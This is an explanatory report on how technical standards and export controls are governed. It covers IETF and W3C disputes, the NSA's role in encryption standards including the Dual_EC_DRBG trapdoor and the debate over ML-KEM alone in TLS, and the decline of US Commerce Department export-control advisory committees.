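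IPv6 has spread slowly mainly because it cannot communicate directly with IPv4. A company that adopted IPv6 early still had to run IPv4 to reach everyone else, so it paid for two systems and gained little. Equipment that let many devices share one address also made the shortage of IPv4 addresses bearable. Adoption was faster where operators badly needed addresses. In India, the mobile company Jio launched in 2016 with plans for hundreds of millions of customers and far too few IPv4 addresses to serve them. India is now among the countries with the highest use of IPv6.

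### Who attends, and who pays

The IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025, including everyone who posted to a mailing list, wrote a draft or registered for a meeting. In its community survey that year, 53% of respondents worked in business, 22% in academia, 9% in civil society and 8% in government. About 41% lived in Europe, 36% in North America, 11% in Asia, and about 3% each in Africa and Latin America. Only 9% were women. The survey was voluntary, so these shares are approximate.

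The IETF has no seats to count, but if it did, business would hold a slight majority, against ANSI's rule of thumb that no interest should have one. But the companies often compete with one another. Cisco employed more IETF authors than any other organization throughout the period that McQuistin and colleagues studied. In 2020 it employed about 12% of them, and Huawei employed 7%. The ten largest affiliations accounted for 35% of authors that year, up from 26% in 2001. Between 2001 and 2020, North America's share of authors fell from 75% to 44%, while Europe's rose from 17% to 40% and Asia's from 6% to 14%. Very few authors came from Africa or South America.

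Broader measures give a less clear picture of concentration. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) traces 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. The variety of organisations grew at first, then levelled off or declined, depending on the activity. The accompanying slides report fewer individuals taking part and roughly stable inequality between organisations. Affiliations are hard to track. *Analysing Internet Standards Development Organisation Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports 282 versions of the name "Huawei" in the IETF's database.

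Countries that lead in IETF participation also tend to stay ahead. Winzen, in *Leaders and participation*, found that countries participate more as they develop technologically, but that persistent gaps between countries reflect who holds the IETF's leadership posts.

Meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society fund the IETF. Its corporate supporters include Akamai, Ericsson, Google and Huawei. Employers make a larger contribution by paying for their engineers' time and travel. Newcomers must also learn a standards body's procedures and customs, which Perkins and colleagues list as another barrier.

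Companies dominate the IETF, but the evidence does not show that any single firm or government has captured it. ICANN participants rated the IETF higher than ICANN, and in 2000 the IETF declined to design its standards to support wiretapping. People are most likely to lose out when no employer pays anyone to represent their interests.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), founded in 1994 by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, writes standards for web pages and browsers. Its members, mostly organisations, pay annual fees, whereas the IETF has no members. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that large American and European companies predominate among the W3C's editors and participants.

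Do Not Track was an attempt to let people refuse online tracking with one browser setting. The browser would add a short signal to every request it sent, and websites and advertisers would be expected to respect it. The US Federal Trade Commission backed the idea in 2010, and the W3C opened a working group in 2011 with browser makers, advertisers, privacy campaigners and academics. In February 2012, at a White House event, the main American advertising alliance promised to honour such a signal.

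Specifying the signal was easy, and the major browsers soon offered it, but the group could not agree on what a website should do when it received the signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people's browsing. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for several purposes and stop only some uses, such as targeted advertising. Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers argued that a default did not express the user's choice.

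A prominent privacy researcher resigned from the group in July 2013, and the advertising alliance left in September. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Most websites had ignored the signal throughout. Users had no practical way to tell whether a website was obeying it, and companies that ignored it generally faced no penalty.

The IETF had met similar resistance two decades earlier. *HTTP Cookies* recounts the politics of the IETF's standard for cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. The 1997 version called for browsers to refuse, by default, cookies from third parties such as advertising networks. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, did not follow this rule.

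### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios require streaming services to protect films against copying. Browsers used to rely on add-on programs for this. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for a web page to communicate with a decryption component in the browser. The standard defines this communication but leaves the component secret and proprietary.

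The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had joined the W3C to contest the plan, objected to its legal effects. US copyright law forbids people to break copy protection, in many cases even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Security researchers who examined the component, or developers who adapted films for disabled viewers, could therefore be sued. The foundation proposed that W3C members promise to use that law only against people who were also breaking another law, but members did not agree on this compromise.

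Berners-Lee, as W3C director, approved the standard in July 2017 without the promise. The foundation then forced the first membership appeal in the W3C's history. Fewer than half of the members took part, and they upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the foundation resigned the same day.

A 58% majority is not consensus by Resnick's standard, but the IETF's method probably would not have produced agreement either. Rough consensus works best when participants agree on what counts as a valid objection, such as evidence that a design will congest a network. Here the two sides disagreed about whether a technical body should be responsible for the legal consequences of its work, which no test could settle.

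A civil society veto would have withheld the W3C's endorsement and perhaps given the foundation more leverage to obtain the promise, but streaming services would almost certainly have kept using the technology. The leading browsers had already built it in because their users wanted to watch films, and Berners-Lee defended approval partly on those grounds.

### When do companies comply?

Simcoe describes standards of this kind as self-enforcing: each company adopts them because its products are worth more when they work with everyone else's. Most of these cases fit that account. Browser makers gained from TLS 1.3 and Encrypted Media Extensions and adopted both quickly. Advertisers stood to lose from Do Not Track and ignored it. IPv6 spread slowly because companies bore its costs immediately, while its benefits depended on whether other companies adopted it too.

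A powerful company can pressure others to adopt a standard, even one that brings them no direct benefit, by penalizing those that refuse. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted website "not secure", which gave site owners a reason to adopt encryption even if they saw no need for it. In 2021 Apple required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and it could remove apps that did not comply. Privacy campaigners at the W3C had no such power, and the companies that do have it choose which standards to back.

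An official order does not always get a standard fully adopted. In 2003 the Pentagon told its own organisations to move to IPv6 by 2008. Its inspector general found in 2014 that the department had shown IPv6 working on its main network but had not completed the move, partly because senior officials had not made it a priority. In 1983 the department had forced an entire network onto TCP/IP by cutting off computers that did not switch, but it disconnected none for failing to move to IPv6.

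Privacy signals have been more effective when backed by legal penalties. Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, makes a narrower request than Do Not Track, asking businesses not to sell or share the user's data. California's privacy rules require many businesses to honour it. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay the state $1.2 million to settle claims, including that it had ignored the signal. The technology had hardly changed since Do Not Track, but California had defined what a company must do on receiving the signal, and its attorney general could investigate and sue.

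## What happens when an intelligence agency helps write a public encryption standard?

A hidden weakness in an encryption standard is even harder to detect than a website that ignores a privacy signal, because products with the weakness work normally and their messages look scrambled to everyone who doesn't know the flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has helped write encryption standards since the 1970s.

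The NSA, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence by intercepting communications, which is easier when encryption is weak. It also protects the government's classified systems, which need strong encryption. A flaw that only the NSA could exploit would let it read other people's messages without exposing the systems it protects to anyone else. Cryptographers call such a flaw "nobody but us", or NOBUS.

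Standards bodies have good reasons to want the agency's help anyway. It employs many mathematicians, and some of their discoveries have been years ahead of public research. NIST, which sets encryption standards for unclassified federal systems, has far fewer cryptographers, and US law requires it to consult the NSA. NIST's standards are also widely used outside the government, because companies that sell to federal agencies usually put the same encryption in the products they sell to everyone else.

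### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. Only IBM submitted a suitable proposal, after a second request in 1974. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it and published the resulting cipher in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Critics said the DES key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message, was too short. An earlier IBM design had used 128 bits, but DES used 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could try all 72 quadrillion DES keys in about a day. Few organisations other than intelligence agencies could have justified the expense. A declassified NSA history later revealed that the agency had wanted only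 48 bits and had compromised on 56.

The critics also distrusted the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to scramble data. IBM had revised them during the NSA's evaluation, and neither organisation would publish the design criteria. Some outsiders suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew about it break the encryption. A US Senate inquiry reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

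More than a decade later, outsiders got evidence they could check. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how that difference passes through the cipher. DES resisted it unusually well, and most changes to the S-boxes made it weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After consulting the NSA, IBM had kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

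The critics were therefore right about the key but wrong about the S-boxes. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Strong S-boxes and a short key also served a common purpose, since a cipher that can be broken only by trying every key favours whoever can afford the largest computer. That may not have been the NSA's reasoning, but in 1977 outsiders could not tell whether its changes had strengthened or weakened the cipher.

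### The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers need a good source of random numbers. Most use a generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. An attacker who can predict the stream can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the NSA designed and promoted. It uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives a new point, *sP*. This is easy to compute, but for a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

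The standard listed two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*, called its state, and repeats two steps, where x(...) means the first coordinate of a point:

- Output: *r* = x(*sQ*), with the first 16 bits removed.
- Next state: *s′* = x(*sP*).

Now suppose that somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They see one full output, *r*, and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. For the correct guess they recover the point *sQ*, apart from its sign, which makes no difference to the result. They multiply this point by *d*:

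*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. The attacker can check the guess against a few bytes of the next output, and then predict everything the generator produces until it takes in fresh randomness. About 32 bytes of output are enough. TLS sends some random bytes unencrypted at the start of each web connection, so an eavesdropper may be able to collect enough output without access to either computer.

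Working out *d* from the published points is infeasible, but whoever creates the points can pick a secret *d* first and use it to derive one point from the other. Generating *Q* by a public procedure that leaves nobody any choice would rule this out, but the standard gave no such derivation.

### Six years between warning and withdrawal

People working on the standard noticed the problem before NIST published the document. According to emails released years later, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked in October 2004 where *Q* came from. A contractor on the project replied that *Q* could have been generated openly, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. In January 2005 two people at Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, filed a patent application that described how to use such a relation between the points to recover a generator's output.

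NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in June 2006 as one of four random number generators in one publication. It was much slower than the other three, and researchers had already found slight biases in its output. An appendix let users generate their own points, but products had to use the published ones to pass the government's validation tests.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference how anyone who knew *d* could predict the generator's output. They did not claim that the NSA knew *d*. The warning was widely reported, but NIST kept the generator in the standard. Many experts assumed that nobody would choose something so slow and suspicious.

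Some products did use Dual_EC_DRBG, and the American company RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2008 an NSA employee also co-wrote an IETF proposal called Extended Random. The IETF never adopted the proposal, which would have made TLS connections reveal more random data and so made the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG much faster.

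NIST acted only after newspapers published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in September 2013. The documents described a programme, with a budget of about $250 million a year, whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. The *New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. It dropped the generator from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015.

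Nobody has published *d*, and the NSA has never admitted to having it. In 2015, Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, called its failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 warning regrettable. A deliberate trapdoor is by far the most likely explanation, given the secret origin of *Q*, the veto on generating it openly and the leaked documents.

Others could also use the trapdoor by replacing *Q* with a point of their own. In December 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own *Q*. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced that point in 2012, which would let anyone who knew the matching *d* decrypt the private connections passing through the firewalls.

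NIST asked seven outside experts to review what had gone wrong, including Ron Rivest, who co-invented the RSA encryption method, and the computer scientist Edward Felten. They found that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own. Their findings were published in July 2014 with a report by NIST's advisory board, which recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more closely with academics and keep fuller records of its decisions. The board accepted that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice, provided it was able to judge and reject that advice. After the review, the law still required NIST to consult the NSA.

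### What open competitions added

NIST had already used a more open method to choose the successor to DES. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a cipher, publish the full design and explain each choice. Entrants then tried to break one another's ciphers. In 2016 NIST began using the same approach to find encryption that would withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if engineers can build one, could break the elliptic-curve and RSA methods now in common use.

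| | DES | Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) | First post-quantum standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal call | May 1973 | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Accepted entries | One suitable proposal | 15 | 69 |
| Public rounds before selection | None | Two | Three |
| Finalists | None | 5 | 7, plus 8 alternates |
| Standard published | January 1977 | November 2001 | August 2024 |
| Time from call to standard | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months | 7 years 8 months |

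The AES contest quickly exposed weak designs. At its first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, before the meeting ended. At the last conference, in April 2000, Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got the most support from attendees, and NIST chose it that October. The NSA tested how the finalists performed in hardware and told NIST that all five were secure enough for unclassified data. In 2003, the NSA approved AES for classified data as well.

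Openness added little time to AES, which took only six months longer than DES. The post-quantum competition took almost twice as long as AES, mostly for reasons unrelated to openness: the mathematics was newer, there were more entries and NIST needed methods for both encryption and digital signatures. Some of the delay was clearly useful. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, published an attack that broke the signature finalist Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. That July, just after NIST kept the encryption method SIKE for a fourth round, researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on one processor core, although its underlying approach had been public for eleven years.

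Attacks like these may also be a reason to doubt the proposals that survived. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, quoted in Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says that half of the proposals submitted in 2017 have been broken. A method that has survived seven years of public attack is much more likely to be secure than one that has faced none, but it could still be broken later.

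The competitions were not fully transparent either. NIST made the final choices, and it could discuss them privately with the NSA. Bernstein, who had worked on several post-quantum entries, sued in 2022 for records of NIST's dealings with the NSA.

### The rejection of Simon and Speck

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) decides by a vote of national delegations, so the United States could not adopt the NSA's designs there on its own. In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors. American delegates, some of them from the NSA, proposed both as ISO standards the following year.

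Delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted. Reuters reported in 2017 that several of them cited the Snowden documents and feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The agency had published little about how it chose the designs. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer on the Belgian delegation, later wrote that NSA staff refused to answer basic questions about the designs and attacked their critics' competence. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee cancelled the project in April 2018.

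Nobody has ever broken the full ciphers, so the committee may have turned down two sound designs because it distrusted their designers. Its decision was still reasonable, because the NSA could have supplied the missing explanations and other ciphers were available. NIST later ran an open competition for the same purpose and chose Ascon, designed by a group of mostly Austrian cryptographers.

After the rejection, a different ISO committee, which writes standards for radio-frequency tags, published specifications for both Simon and Speck later in 2018. An agency with enough staff can take a proposal to several committees, and if one rejects it out of distrust, another can still accept it.

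### Pervasive monitoring as an attack

The Snowden documents also led the IETF to change its policy. At a meeting in November 2013, participants hummed in favour of treating mass surveillance as a technical threat. The resulting RFC 7258, published in May 2014, defines pervasive monitoring as an attack that protocol designers should counter where possible. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, regardless of who is monitoring or why, so the term covers monitoring by the NSA, a foreign agency or a criminal group.

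The policy requires only that designers be able to explain how they took monitoring into account, and they can conclude that a defence is impractical. It also did not exclude intelligence agencies from the IETF. In December 2013, participants in the IETF's sister research organisation asked for the removal of an NSA employee who co-chaired its cryptography group. The organisation's chair refused, arguing that co-chairs had little power over the group's technical conclusions and that people take part as individuals.

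### The dispute over a second layer

RFC 7258 came up again in a dispute over post-quantum encryption for TLS. Adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer, so browser makers and website operators want to replace the way two computers agree on a key. The main replacement is ML-KEM, the encryption method that won NIST's competition under the name Kyber.

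Most early adopters use a hybrid, in which the two computers run both ML-KEM and an established elliptic-curve method called X25519, then combine the resulting secrets into one key. An attacker has to break both methods to recover the key. In 2025 the IETF's TLS working group took up a draft that specifies ML-KEM alone. The NSA's purchasing rules for national security systems, known as CNSA 2.0, call for ML-KEM but do not require a second method.

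#### The case for a standalone version

Supporters of the draft mostly accept that hybrids are the better default. Viktor Dukhovni, a software engineer, argued on a cryptography mailing list (Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*) that publication would only give a stable description to people who had already decided to use ML-KEM alone. In the second *WG Last Call*, the working group's request for final objections, Robert Relyea of Red Hat similarly said that some of his customers would want ML-KEM alone whatever he recommended, and that software libraries would supply it with or without an IETF document.

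*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that standards groups responsible for Wi-Fi and open mobile networks also supported publication, and that the main mobile standards body asked for stable references. Using a single method also makes software simpler. If quantum computers arrive, the elliptic-curve half will no longer protect recorded traffic.

Supporters also reject the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG. ML-KEM has no fixed point like *Q* that could hide a secret relation, because each new key pair gets its own public values from a fresh seed, using a procedure anyone can repeat. In the online discussion *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025), a commenter called FiloSottile added that the NSA requires ML-KEM for its own top-secret information. If the agency knew of an ordinary mathematical weakness, it would be putting American secrets at risk, because others could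 find the weakness too.

#### The case against

Williams (2025) points out in *NSA up to their old tricks* that Bernstein alleges neither a trapdoor nor a known weakness in ML-KEM, only that it might turn out to be weak. Opponents of using ML-KEM alone argue that a hybrid, which combines it with an older algorithm such as X25519, protects against this possibility while adding very little data. X25519 adds 32 bytes to the 1,184-byte public key of the usual version of ML-KEM. A specialist in the formal verification of TLS wrote in reply to a *WG Last Call* that hybrids stay secure if either part fails, and that the draft gave no reason for discarding this property.

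The NSA's purchasing power strengthens the objection. Rich Salz, an engineer at Akamai, had argued that the draft was unimportant because nobody was using it. Williams replied that the agency's rules could require companies seeking government contracts to add the standalone version. Once it is in their products, other customers may switch it on, by choice or by mistake. The cryptographer Tanja Lange warned that readers would take any IETF publication as an endorsement.

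Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, took a position between the two camps. In *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3* (2026), he concluded that hybrids are preferable until a quantum computer can fully break the older methods. But he told the working group that a later version of the draft had resolved his technical objections, and he gave no opinion on whether to publish it.

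#### Three last calls

The working group's chairs asked for final objections three times. They found no consensus after the first *WG Last Call*, which ended in November 2025. After the second, in February 2026, Bernstein (2026) counted 22 people against publication, including Stephen Farrell, a co-author of RFC 7258, and 21 in favour. Both sides campaigned during the third, which ran from 24 June to 8 July. *NSA and IETF, part 9* (Bernstein, cr.yp.to, 2026) lists 82 opponents, and six NSA employees among the supporters.

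On 19 July the co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. More people supported the draft than opposed it, but Salowey said raw numbers did not settle the matter. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. An official who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography asked how the chairs had reached that figure. Salowey answered that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

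By Resnick's standard, the chairs were right to discount a recruited campaign, but they also had to show that the group had answered the objections. A percentage doesn't show that, especially when outsiders can't reproduce it. Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision was defensible but criticises the chairs for the same reason.

Bernstein had been appealing since the group adopted the draft in April 2025. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) answered one appeal that October, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) answered another in January 2026. Bernstein appealed to the steering group again that month in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2026). In April, he appealed to the board in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2026), arguing, among other things, that the draft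 violated RFC 7258. The board denied that appeal on 30 June. The two sides then disagreed about what its answer meant, and according to Wouters (2026) in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the board had to issue a clarification.

Bernstein also complains on cr.yp.to of conflicts of interest, saying that one of the working group's chairs wrote the draft and that most members of the Internet Architecture Board work for defence contractors. The first complaint deserves an answer, although a different chair announced the decision. The second is weaker because Bernstein counts Google, Cisco and Comcast as defence contractors, and by that standard few large technology companies could supply an impartial member.

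He has had his own disputes with the chairs over conduct. In October 2025 they held his messages for review for 30 days, citing disruptive behaviour. He regards this as censorship of dissent. He also has a professional stake in the outcome, since he designed X25519 and worked on a rival to Kyber.

#### Where the dispute stands

The critics won some changes. The IETF will label the standalone version as not recommended, and the revised draft explains that this label means the IETF has made no statement about the version's suitability. The draft also warns that ML-KEM can expose raw output from a random-number generator, and cites research on how attackers could have exploited Dual_EC_DRBG in TLS. The draft is informational, whereas the hybrid specification, edited by Kwiatkowski (2026), became a standards-track document in August 2026 with the IETF's recommendation.

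The steering group issued an IETF-wide *Last Call* on the standalone draft on 30 July. After comments closed on 13 August, the draft needed only the steering group's approval to be published. The precedent favoured its supporters. On 8 July, IESG's *Document Action* (2026) had approved a parallel draft on post-quantum signatures, to which some of the same people objected.

NIST has meanwhile made hybrids easier to use in government. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the older methods. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan confirms a way for hybrid key exchange to pass federal validation. Civilian agencies can therefore buy validated products without giving up the second layer, whatever the NSA requires for national security systems.

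### Which safeguards work without trust?

The most effective safeguard against a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG takes little effort. A standards body can refuse any fixed number unless its proposers show how they derived it. For SHA-256, a widely used method for fingerprinting data, the NSA took the constants from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers, which left little room to choose values with a hidden property. Requiring a similar derivation for Dual_EC_DRBG would have forced the NSA to generate *Q* openly or withdraw it.

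Letting outside researchers attack a cipher catches a wider range of flaws, but only those they know how to find. IBM and the NSA understood differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, about sixteen years before Biham and Shamir published it. During those years, an agency could have promoted a cipher vulnerable to the technique, and an open competition might well have chosen it. A second layer of encryption limits the damage from a flaw that nobody has detected.

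Open mailing lists show who argued for what, if participants name their real employers. The six NSA employees did so in July 2026, so others could weigh their support accordingly. But a mailing list would not have revealed RSA's contract with the agency.

Other safeguards mostly depend on outsiders trusting someone. Validation tests confirm that a product follows the standard, so they passed products with Dual_EC_DRBG and even required the suspect points. Mandatory consultation with the NSA gives NIST expertise, but it protects nobody unless NIST can check the advice. Appeals within the IETF can correct a chair who broke the rules, but they cannot establish whether ML-KEM is secure, and they offer little protection when the chairs don't disclose their reasoning.

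Detecting a flaw also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Shumow and Ferguson explained the trapdoor in a short conference talk, and any competent cryptographer could check their reasoning. NIST had the authority to withdraw the generator immediately, but it acted only six years later, after a leak of classified documents.

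## Do governments follow the committees that advise them on export controls?

The technical advisory committees (TACs) that advise the US Commerce Department on export controls cannot change a rule themselves, whereas NIST can withdraw its own encryption standards. If committee members find a mistake in a rule and agree on a correction, officials can ignore it without giving a reason.

### What the committees advise on

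Export controls restrict sales of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign buyers. The US State Department controls weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, such as machine tools, thermal cameras and advanced chips, which have both civilian and military applications. BIS publishes a list of these items, and companies need a licence to send them to many countries and customers.

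Breaching export controls can be expensive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. The sum was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows.

The list usually defines an item by a technical threshold, and a poorly chosen threshold is easy to avoid. In October 2022 the bureau restricted chips that exceeded both a set level of computing performance and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but a connection speed of 400. A year later the bureau dropped the connection-speed test. A chip designer could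 probably have predicted the workaround, and a TAC is supposed to supply that kind of knowledge.

TACs also advise on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get a comparable product from another country. If they can, a control costs American companies sales without denying anyone the technology.

Finally, TACs review draft rules. US law lets the bureau put an export rule into effect without publishing a draft for comment, as the bureau noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A committee's members may therefore be the only people outside government who see a rule before companies have to obey it.

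### Ten committees and little influence

The department has used such committees for more than fifty years. The one for machine tools and robots dates to 1973, according to a charter from the Bureau of Industry and Security. *A Proposal for Increased Use of Industry Technical Expertise* (Freedenberg, 1991) described the system near its height, with ten committees that together held roughly 80 meetings a year. Freedenberg, a lawyer, had run the department's export controls in the late 1980s.

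About 90% of the members came from industry, and the rest from the Commerce, Defense and State departments and the intelligence agencies. Anyone could attend a meeting and present a paper, except while members discussed a particular licence application or a confidential proposal to lift controls. Industry members had to leave after four consecutive years, which Freedenberg thought wasted their experience. Some of them were appointed because of party politics.

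No agency had to follow a committee's advice or accept its factual findings. The semiconductor committee, which included engineers from companies such as Intel and Hewlett-Packard, met several times a year and repeatedly recommended looser controls on chip-making equipment. But during the 1980s the Defense Department had a policy of not relaxing controls on anything used to make semiconductors, and nobody told the committee. Its recommendations went into reviews between departments and had no visible result, except in 1987, when the government lifted controls on silicon wafer saws.

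This treatment also made later advice worse. Freedenberg observed that members who saw no results skipped meetings, put less effort into their recommendations or discouraged talented colleagues from joining.

The Pentagon had its own experts. A research institute that worked for it ran twelve technical working groups, which maintained a list of militarily critical technologies. About half the members were government staff and the rest came from companies and universities, and all had security clearances. With two sets of advisers, each department could cite the experts who agreed with it. Freedenberg worried about "dueling industry experts" and wanted the TACs to be the main channel for company advice.

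The TACs' influence grew around 1990. One of their members joined talks in Paris at CoCom, the body through which Western allies coordinated their Cold War export controls, although the government would not pay the travel costs. The committees also helped draft a much shorter "core list" of controlled products. But the US president had already decided to cut the list to a minimum, so they were advising on the details of a change political leaders wanted.

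### From six committees to two

The Bureau of Industry and Security had six technical advisory committees at the start of 2025. According to the bureau's page on the regulations and procedures committee, its members came from Sandia National Laboratories and from companies such as Apple, Boeing and Northrop Grumman.

Contact with the public shrank quickly that year. In March the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff to limit conversations with companies. In June a staff member mentioned at an open committee session that the bureau was working on a rule to extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reports that industry observers and officials noticed a change after that meeting. When the same committee met again on 9 September, its public session lasted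 36 seconds, while previous sessions had run for hours. The public sessions of five consecutive TAC meetings each lasted under a minute, with every caller muted.

The bureau had some reason for caution, because advance notice of a rule gives its targets time to stockpile goods or reorganise their ownership. But officials could have kept unpublished rules secret and still let people speak.

An earlier version of the bureau's page, *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, lists 14 meetings in 2025 that the bureau neither cancelled nor postponed. The bureau cancelled all seven meetings planned for October to December. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November probably explains most of these cancellations, but not that of the 9 December meeting.

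By late 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed only two committees and no upcoming meetings. One committee advises on emerging technology. The other is new and covers deregulation and simplification. Its page, *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*, has "Coming soon" in place of a description and a list of members.

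The five missing committees covered information systems, materials, sensors, transport and regulations. They were still on the page with the 2025 calendar, so they were probably removed in 2026. The bureau's page gives no date or reason for their removal. The Department of Commerce closed 14 advisory committees in February 2025, saying they had fulfilled their purposes, but its *Federal Advisory Committees* shows that none of them was an export-control TAC. A separate group that advised the president on export controls ended that September, when President Trump did not renew it.

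The same department list still includes all six of the older TACs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had also renewed the information-systems committee's charter for 2025 to 2027, so it may have left some committees dormant without formally abolishing them. The new committee's name suggests that it took over the work on regulations, with a narrower aim.

### The 2026 charter

The emerging-technology committee is the most relevant to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in August 2026, allows up to 50 members with expertise in fields such as AI, quantum technology, national security policy and academic research. The Commerce Secretary appoints them and can dismiss them at any time. They elect their own chair, but a bureau official approves every meeting and agenda and can end a meeting.

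Members need a top-secret clearance or its Energy Department equivalent, although people still waiting for one can join less sensitive discussions. They must also sign non-disclosure agreements that cover non-public information even when it is unclassified. These rules let officials share intelligence with members, such as how a foreign army uses chips. But they also reduce the number of independent experts who can serve and prevent members from telling the public when the bureau has ignored their advice.

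The committee costs an estimated $27,498 a year, including about a third of one employee's time. With all 50 places filled, that would be about $550 per member. The government does not pay members or cover their travel, so members without an employer willing to pay must cover their own expenses. The budget is too small for the committee to commission its own tests or research.

The charter exempts the committee from parts of the law on federal advisory committees, including the duties to open meetings to the public and release records. Congress created this exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, before the recent clampdown. The bureau has still held short open sessions. The Federal Register notice for the committee's meeting on 2 June 2026 listed a 15-minute open session, followed by a closed session of up to six and a half hours.

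### Complaints from Congress and from industry

Members of Congress from both parties think the bureau is too lenient. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused it in a December 2023 review of giving exporters' interests too much weight against national security. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren demanded information on the administration's "failure to enforce" controls on AI chips for China, according to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

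Companies complain that the bureau no longer listens. One industry lawyer told Export Compliance Daily, "We're all reading shadows on the wall." *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that the wait for licences had reached its longest in more than 30 years. In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) found that the department was engaging less with industry while emphasising enforcement.

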